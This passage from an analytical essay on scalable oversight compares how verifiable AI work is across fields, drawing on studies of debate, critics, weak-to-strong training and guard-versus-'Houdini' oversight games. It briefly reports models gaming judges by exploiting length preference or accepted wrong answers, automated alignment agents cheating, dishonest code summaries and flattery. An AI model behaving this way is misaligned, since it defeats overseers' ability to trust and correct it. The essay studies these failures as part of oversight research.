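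Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic's effect after the peak matters more. Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. With a critic, accuracy held up for many more training steps. In a field without known answers, nobody could measure this drop in accuracy, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

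The critic was not automatically honest. In early runs it came to win on almost every problem by writing longer and longer criticisms, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They acknowledge that this limit also prevents it from explaining a complicated fault properly, which would matter more in policy analysis than in a problem with a numerical answer.

### When the judge is a person

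In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on claims about ten developments in science and technology that few non-specialists know about. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each. By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no clear difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

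With two possible answers, 57.6% is only modestly better than tossing a coin. If the judges were equally accurate about true and false claims, t/f would be about 1.4. A weighted vote of several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which corresponds to a t/f of about 1.9. Carro and colleagues also report a benefit on related questions that the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance.

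Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. In one version of the test, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Replacing people with cheaper AI judges may therefore lose the benefit of debate.

In ordinary use, an overseer usually knows which answer the AI system favours. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. All the participants knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not more accurate overall. For example, a 15-point gain on the quarter of questions that GPT-4 gets wrong would be cancelled out by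 a five-point loss on the rest. A doctor might still prefer this method, because accepting a wrong diagnosis can do far more harm than doubting a right one.

In a second study, people researched GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency of people to favour information that supports what they already believe. It is a particular danger in fields such as policy, where a search can turn up support for almost any position. Accountability may help. In a 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

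Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the success may have come from people answering what they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't. A review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that when AI was better than people at a task, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. The dermatologists who used CORA showed the same pattern.

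Repeating a weak check a few times can make up for its weakness, but only if the checks are independent and the error rate of each is low enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Suppose a check passes 30% of false claims and the person makes a mistake 10% of the time. A false claim then gets through one check at most 40% of the time, and through five independent checks at most about 1% of the time. If the check instead passes 85% of false claims, the limit after five checks is 77%. Programmers can often run several quite different tests on the same code, but five economists who review the same forecast may share an assumption, so their checks would not be independent.

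### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training by letting small models stand in for human overseers. They trained a weak model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

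(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels. Training on the weak labels has then recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
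|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence in the student's own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the gap was small | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | A series of models gave no gain |

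On the language questions, rewarding the student for confidence raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. The reward left the student freer to disagree with its supervisor's mistakes. No single method worked in every setting.

The weak result on preferences is discouraging for fields without clear answers, because companies use predictions of human preferences to train chatbots for such work. The stronger results may also be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had already read a great deal of text showing people performing these tasks. A system with superhuman knowledge of military strategy, for example, may have no text at that level to draw on. Future systems may also predict human judgments better, which would make it easier for them to copy human errors.

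*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) later gave some support to that concern. It examined four ways of training on weak supervision and found that such training can fail when the strong model becomes confidently wrong about examples in the weak model's blind spots. Rewarding confidence could make these errors worse. The study suggests watching for unusual variation in the strong model's answers as an early warning.

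Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an attempt to have Claude improve weak-to-strong training. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working largely on their own, beat a human team on the same measure, but that the gains disappeared in production. Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical when outcomes can be graded. It also says that the agents cheated in ways it had not anticipated.

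### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play games in which a "guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They then rated the models with the Elo system, which chess uses to rank players. A guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

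1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The guard therefore has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Each model also has a general rating, from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

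They used these ratings to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the game gives guards a 400-point head start, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill. Overseeing a system 400 points stronger in a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Without the head start, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, so a longer chain doesn't help when the game favours the Houdini.

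| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Inspect a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These rates fall further for stronger systems, but they are poor guides to whole fields. A judge guessing at random would win half of all single debates, so 51.7% is much less impressive than it looks beside the other figures. The main debate results come from a set of short factual questions, and on one of the other question sets a judge's general ability made little difference. In Wargames, another AI system tells the story and decides whether the escape worked, so its decision can't be checked against a real outcome. The guards in these games had nothing comparable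 to the months of market data a company has when choosing a strategy, or the tests a programmer can run.

### Checks that need no right answer

Some questions cross so many specialities that no single expert can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) propose asking each expert only to rule out an answer in their own field. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the illness is.

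Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different speciality. The overseer sends every question to one specialist chosen at random, who says whether the answer from their field is right. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let q be the share on which the AI system had avoided the rejected answer. An estimate of the system's accuracy is then

(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

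With four options and q at 90%, the estimated accuracy is 70%. A correction is needed because a system can avoid the rejected answer and still be wrong, but the correction makes the estimate less precise. At 70% accuracy, an overseer needs about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 full answers.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on medical and financial benchmarks. It suits diagnosis better than most fields, because medicine already has specialities and lists of possible diseases. A housing policy question, for example, has no short list of answers, one of which is correct. The method depends on the specialists being right about what they rule out. It also measures only how often a system is right, so a doctor would still not know whether to accept its diagnosis for a particular patient.

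An overseer can also look for contradictions, which reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this method to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess program gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get better and then worse over time, which a record cannot do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

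Consistency checks are useful in strategy and policy because they give immediate results. If an adviser puts the chance of a recession this year at 30% and the chance of one within two years at 25%, the client can reject the pair of forecasts today. But passing the check proves little. An adviser who assumes house prices always rise can give consistent forecasts that all fail in a crash.

### Would these methods change the grades?

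At most, these methods would raise a field's grade for verifiability. They don't make a policy's results arrive sooner or make an operation reversible. On the evidence so far, they would not move any field up a full grade, though they would help some fields more than others.

| Field | Most useful method | Evidence | Verifiability with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Critique of written proofs | Kenton and colleagues found better training on problems with known answers | Written proofs stay partial |
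| Software | Critique that supplies a failing input | Elasky and colleagues found a gain in one of three model pairs on code | Stays partial |
| Experimental science | Debate and critique | Carro and colleagues found that people judged existing claims better | Causal claims stay partial, untested hypotheses weak |
| Medicine | Warnings from other models, and divided supervision | A trial with physicians, and benchmarks by Yin and colleagues | Stays partial |
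| Strategy | Consistency checks | Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in forecasts | Forecasts stay partial, one-off decisions weak |
| Policy | Decomposition and consistency checks | Indirect, from forecasting | One-off national policies stay weak |
| AI safety research | Critique and weak-to-strong training | Gains on tasks with measurable results | Conceptual work stays weak |

AI-assisted checking has the best prospects in mathematics and software, because an AI critic can point to a false step in a proof or supply an input that makes a program fail, and the overseer can confirm the fault. The checking remains partial for software and written proofs because the critic can miss faults.

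In science, a critic might notice a missing control experiment, which the overseer could then order. Elasky and colleagues suggested something similar but did not test it. Carro and colleagues' judges decided between claims whose truth was already known, so their improvement is little evidence that judges would also improve on new hypotheses.

Medicine has more direct evidence, because warnings from other models helped physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. The grade is still partial because those models can make the same error.

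Decomposition would help a council separate the forecast in a housing proposal from the value judgement, and consistency checks could expose a careless forecast. Neither method would show what would have happened without the policy. AI critique looks less promising, since the AI reviewer in Miao and colleagues' experiment passed most of the slanted analyses.

Companies have reason to try these methods on AI safety research first, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Chen and colleagues caution that their automated methods may not work for open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic expects the main difficulty to shift from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that AI researchers can work towards without overfitting. Choosing those evaluations is conceptual work, and none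 of the experiments described here tested whether an AI critic helps people do it well.

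## Can the fields be put in a single order?

The grades from the separate fields can be compared because no AI-assisted method has yet moved a field up a full grade. Each field includes several kinds of work, so the table uses the kind that people outside the field most often want from it, such as a proof from mathematicians or a diagnosis from doctors.

| Field | Work | Verifiability | Feedback delay | Ground truth | Cost of error |
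|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A formal proof of a vetted statement | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Software | Code that does what the customer wanted | Partial | Strong | Strong | Strong if the company can roll it back, weak in critical systems |
| Experimental science | A causal claim, such as how a drug works | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Medicine | A diagnosis that a test can settle | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial for one patient, weak for a widely used system |
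| Strategy | A one-off decision, such as a merger | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| AI safety research | An overall safety assessment | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Policy | A one-off national policy | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Where an earlier grade for delay or ground truth was a range, such as "partial or weak", the table gives the better one. It keeps both grades for cost of error, because that depends on where people use the work.

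### Comparing fields without weights

One field ranks as easier to supervise than another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Engineers call this rule Pareto dominance, and *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) introduces it for problems in which several aims conflict. Mathematics ranks as easier than software because it has a better grade for verifiability and no worse grade on any other criterion.

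The result is a partial order. Mwafise (2024) explains in *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* that if A ranks above B and B above C in such an order, then A must rank above C. But the order doesn't have to rank every pair. If A is better on one criterion and B on another, neither ranks above the other.

The seven fields form 21 pairs, and the rule settles the order of 18 of them whatever the cost grades. Mathematics is easier to supervise than the other six fields. Software, experimental science and medicine are each easier than strategy, AI safety research and policy. Strategy is easier than AI safety research, which is easier than policy.

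The three open pairs are all among software, experimental science and medicine:

- Software and experimental science: code gets faster feedback and has a clearer ground truth than a causal claim, but faulty code in a power grid can do more harm.
- Experimental science and medicine: a diagnosis also has faster feedback and a clearer ground truth than a causal claim, but a flaw in a widely used diagnostic system can do more harm.
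- Software and medicine: the grades differ only on cost of error. Code that a company can roll back is easier to supervise than any diagnosis, while code in a radiotherapy machine is harder than the diagnosis of a single patient.

Mwafise notes that every partial order can be extended to a complete list consistent with it. Here the three disputed fields can go in any order between mathematics and strategy, so anyone who publishes a single ranking has chosen one of six such lists.

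Using the worse grade wherever delay or ground truth had a range leaves the same three pairs unordered, but AI safety research and policy then tie. Their order also depends on how coarse the scale for cost of error is, because a weak grade covers both a failed housing policy and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system. A scale that separated these would make the two fields impossible to order, since AI safety research has clearer ground truth but its mistakes could do more damage.

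### How weights decide the open pairs

One way to get a complete ranking is to give 2 points for a strong rating, 1 for partial and 0 for weak, multiply each by a weight and add them up. Suppose verifiability has a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. A causal claim then scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and code in a critical system scores 3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 7. If cost of error has the weight of 3 instead, the causal claim still scores 6 but the code scores 5, so their order reverses.

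| Work | Verifiability counts triple | Cost of error counts triple | Delay and cost of error both count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a company can roll back | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| Diagnosis of one patient | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Code in a critical system | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Diagnosis by a widely used system | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Causal claim in experimental science | 6 | 6 | 8 |

A laboratory training a model has good reason to give verifiability extra weight, because it needs many reliable verdicts and loses little when the model gets an answer wrong during training. It might also give speed extra weight, since Wei argues that AI has progressed faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

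A hospital buys software, relies on diagnoses and reads research, and a mistake in any of these can injure its patients. It therefore has good reason to give the most weight to the harm an error could cause. If it does, it should be more willing to accept an AI system's causal claim than its change to radiotherapy software, provided nobody treats patients based on the claim alone.

A government also has to worry about harm, but a national mistake keeps affecting people until somebody notices it. If the government therefore weighs the delay in noticing an error as heavily as the harm the error does, the causal claim falls back to last place.

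No positive weights could make strategy easier to supervise than mathematics, because mathematics is at least as good on every criterion. Weights affect the order only when each of two fields is better on some criterion. The scores are only an illustration, because adding them up doesn't account for the need for better checks where errors are more harmful.

The people who choose the weights may not bear the harm from mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that companies spend more on checking when they are liable for failures, as in healthcare, finance and defence. The earlier threshold for accepting work was 95.2% when wrong work does 20 times as much harm as right work does good. At the same ratio, a company that gets all the benefit but pays for only a tenth of the harm comes out ahead by accepting work that it is more than 66.7% sure is right.

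### Do tasks differ more within a field than between fields?

The strongest objection to ranking fields is that a field is too broad to have a single grade. Catalini and colleagues treat jobs as bundles of tasks, some much easier to measure than others, so AI can do some of the tasks in a profession but not the rest. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks instead of fields, using a language model to score 17,951 combinations of task and occupation, about 20 for each of 894 occupations. One score concerns how people can verify the work, from code, which either compiles or doesn't, to the results of psychotherapy, on which professionals disagree. The scores are a model's estimates, not measurements, but the study shows that comparing work task by task is practical.

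The grades for the seven fields support the objection. They cover 21 kinds of work, from formal proofs to judgements about which policy outcome is better. Each kind of work scores between 0 and 8, with equal weights and the better grade used wherever there is a range.[^] Only about 23% of the variation in these scores is between fields, and the rest is within them. Sorting the same scores into groups at random would put about 30% of the variation between groups on average, so an overseer can infer very little about a kind of work's score from its field.

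This calculation overstates the problem, because the kinds of work in each field include deliberate contrasts, such as a board game and a merger. An average over everything that people in a field do all day might separate the fields better. Even so, six tasks from three fields show how badly a field's name can mislead:

| Task | Verifiability | Feedback delay | Ground truth | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
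| Mathematics: confirm a formal proof of a vetted statement | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Policy: choose the tax reminder that gets more people to pay | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Medicine: adjust an insulin dose using frequent blood tests | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Medicine: choose a treatment for a slow-growing cancer | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Mathematics: judge whether a theorem will prove important | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
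| Policy: decide whether to join a currency union | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

These tasks can be ranked in one order without any weights, except that the proof and the tax reminder tie. Policy has a task at each end of the order. An overseer who trusted AI with mathematics but not with policy would accept its opinion on which theorems matter and refuse its help with tax letters, even though a simple randomised trial could check the letters within weeks.

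A ranking of fields is still useful when people have to set rules before they know the tasks. Medical regulators, insurers and scientific journals each deal with a whole field, and they need a default level of scrutiny for work that nobody has examined closely. Tasks in a field can also share tools for checking work. Mathlib helps people check theorems in many branches of mathematics, and a good system of patient records helps them check many treatments.

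The individual grades are more useful than the ranking for deciding what to improve. A council can shorten the delay by running a pilot, and a software company can reduce the harm from errors by releasing changes gradually. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes verifiability as "a function of available resources and compute", so a field's grade can rise as checking becomes more practical, as it has for formal proofs. However, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* says that even better-trained judges and structured deliberation would probably not be enough for the hardest research tasks, because human judgement is limited.

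### Hard to supervise and soon unsupervisable

A field becomes unsupervisable, whatever its difficulty, once AI has surpassed its overseers and the remaining checks no longer work. Before AI surpasses them, overseers can redo a sample of the work and compare the results. Afterwards, they depend on checks that need less skill than the work itself, such as a proof checker, a laboratory test or the final score of a game.

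AI can surpass human experts in a field long before or long after its work becomes hard to check. AI passed the best human Go players in 2016, but people can still measure a Go program's strength by having it play. Advice on one-off national policy was hard to check long before language models existed. If AI becomes clearly better than human analysts at giving such advice, overseers will have no strong check left.

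Catalini and colleagues model a similar pair of changes with two costs, one for having AI do a task and one for having a person verify the result. They get four zones:

| | People can afford to verify the work | Verifying the work is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| AI is more expensive than a person | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

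Much everyday software has moved from the Human Artisan Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone and will stay there as long as companies can afford good enough checks. A long-term policy question starts in the Pure Tacit Zone. Once AI can answer it cheaply enough, the question moves to the Runaway Risk Zone without passing through the Safe Industrial Zone.

Their cost of verifying a task is

w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the outcome emerges, and S is the expert's experience. The time matters even if the review itself takes an hour, because the expert remains responsible for the decision until the outcome is known. Catalini and colleagues conclude that corporate strategy and macroeconomic policy are "prohibitively expensive to audit".

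More experienced experts don't necessarily make verification cheaper. If an expert has four times a colleague's experience but charges eight times as much, verification costs twice as much because the wage rises more than the experience. In the model, experience also declines as AI takes over the routine work that beginners learn from. If experts get half as much practice, their experience eventually halves and verification costs twice as much at the same wage, so checks could fail even if AI stopped improving.

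The model is theoretical, and the evidence from colonoscopy on whether people lose their skills is mixed. The formula has no term for how often the expert is wrong, so it can show that a check is affordable but not that it works. AI may also become cheaper than a person years before it becomes better, so companies may start using it for a task while their staff can still catch its mistakes.

### Thirty-seven leading models in five years

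Slow feedback has a further disadvantage when developers keep replacing their models. GPT-4 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for even 100 days. Seventeen models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

A median can be misleading for adding up long periods, but here the average is the same. There were 16 changes of leader in the 784 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5.5 Pro, which is one every 49 days. At that pace, the number of changes before a result arrives would be:

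| Result | Delay | Changes of leader |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour size in treated mice | 4 weeks | Usually none or one |
| Cancers that a screening round missed | 2 years | 15 |
| Whether a new factory has paid for itself | 5 years | 37 |
| Adult earnings of children whose families moved | 20 years | 149 |

By the time a company learns whether an AI system gave good advice about a factory, it has probably stopped using that system.

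Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically meaningful, so the figure of 37 somewhat overstates how fast the lead changes. Most organisations also don't switch to whichever company is ahead, but those that stay with one company still face frequent new versions. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 within 259 days, a pace that would produce about 28 new versions in five years. Nobody knows whether either pace will last five years.

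One reply is that lessons about one model may carry over to its successors, which often share its training data and methods. Carlsmith suggests testing models in a very wide range of situations and studying how different kinds of training change their behaviour. If one kind of training reliably makes models flatter their users, overseers can look for flattery in the next model trained that way, without waiting five years for the consequences.

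How well this works probably depends on the lesson. Dishonest code summaries became far rarer between two of Anthropic's releases, so a reviewer who relied on the older rate would have badly misjudged the newer model. Lessons about the overseers should last longer, because companies replace overseers less often than models. For example, the finding that doctors tend to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a plausible citation could remain useful through many model releases.

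Overseers can also reuse results that took years to arrive. Once a company has collected enough strategic questions with known outcomes to judge an adviser, it can test each new model on them in an afternoon instead of spending years building a new record. This works only if the model has not seen the answers. Carlsmith's idea of keeping recent events out of the training data would ensure this, though he notes that training separate models for the purpose would be much more expensive. A company could more easily use private decisions whose results it never published. Even then, a model that would have chosen well in the market of 2021 may not understand the market of 2026, and a one-off national policy may have no comparable past cases to test the model on.
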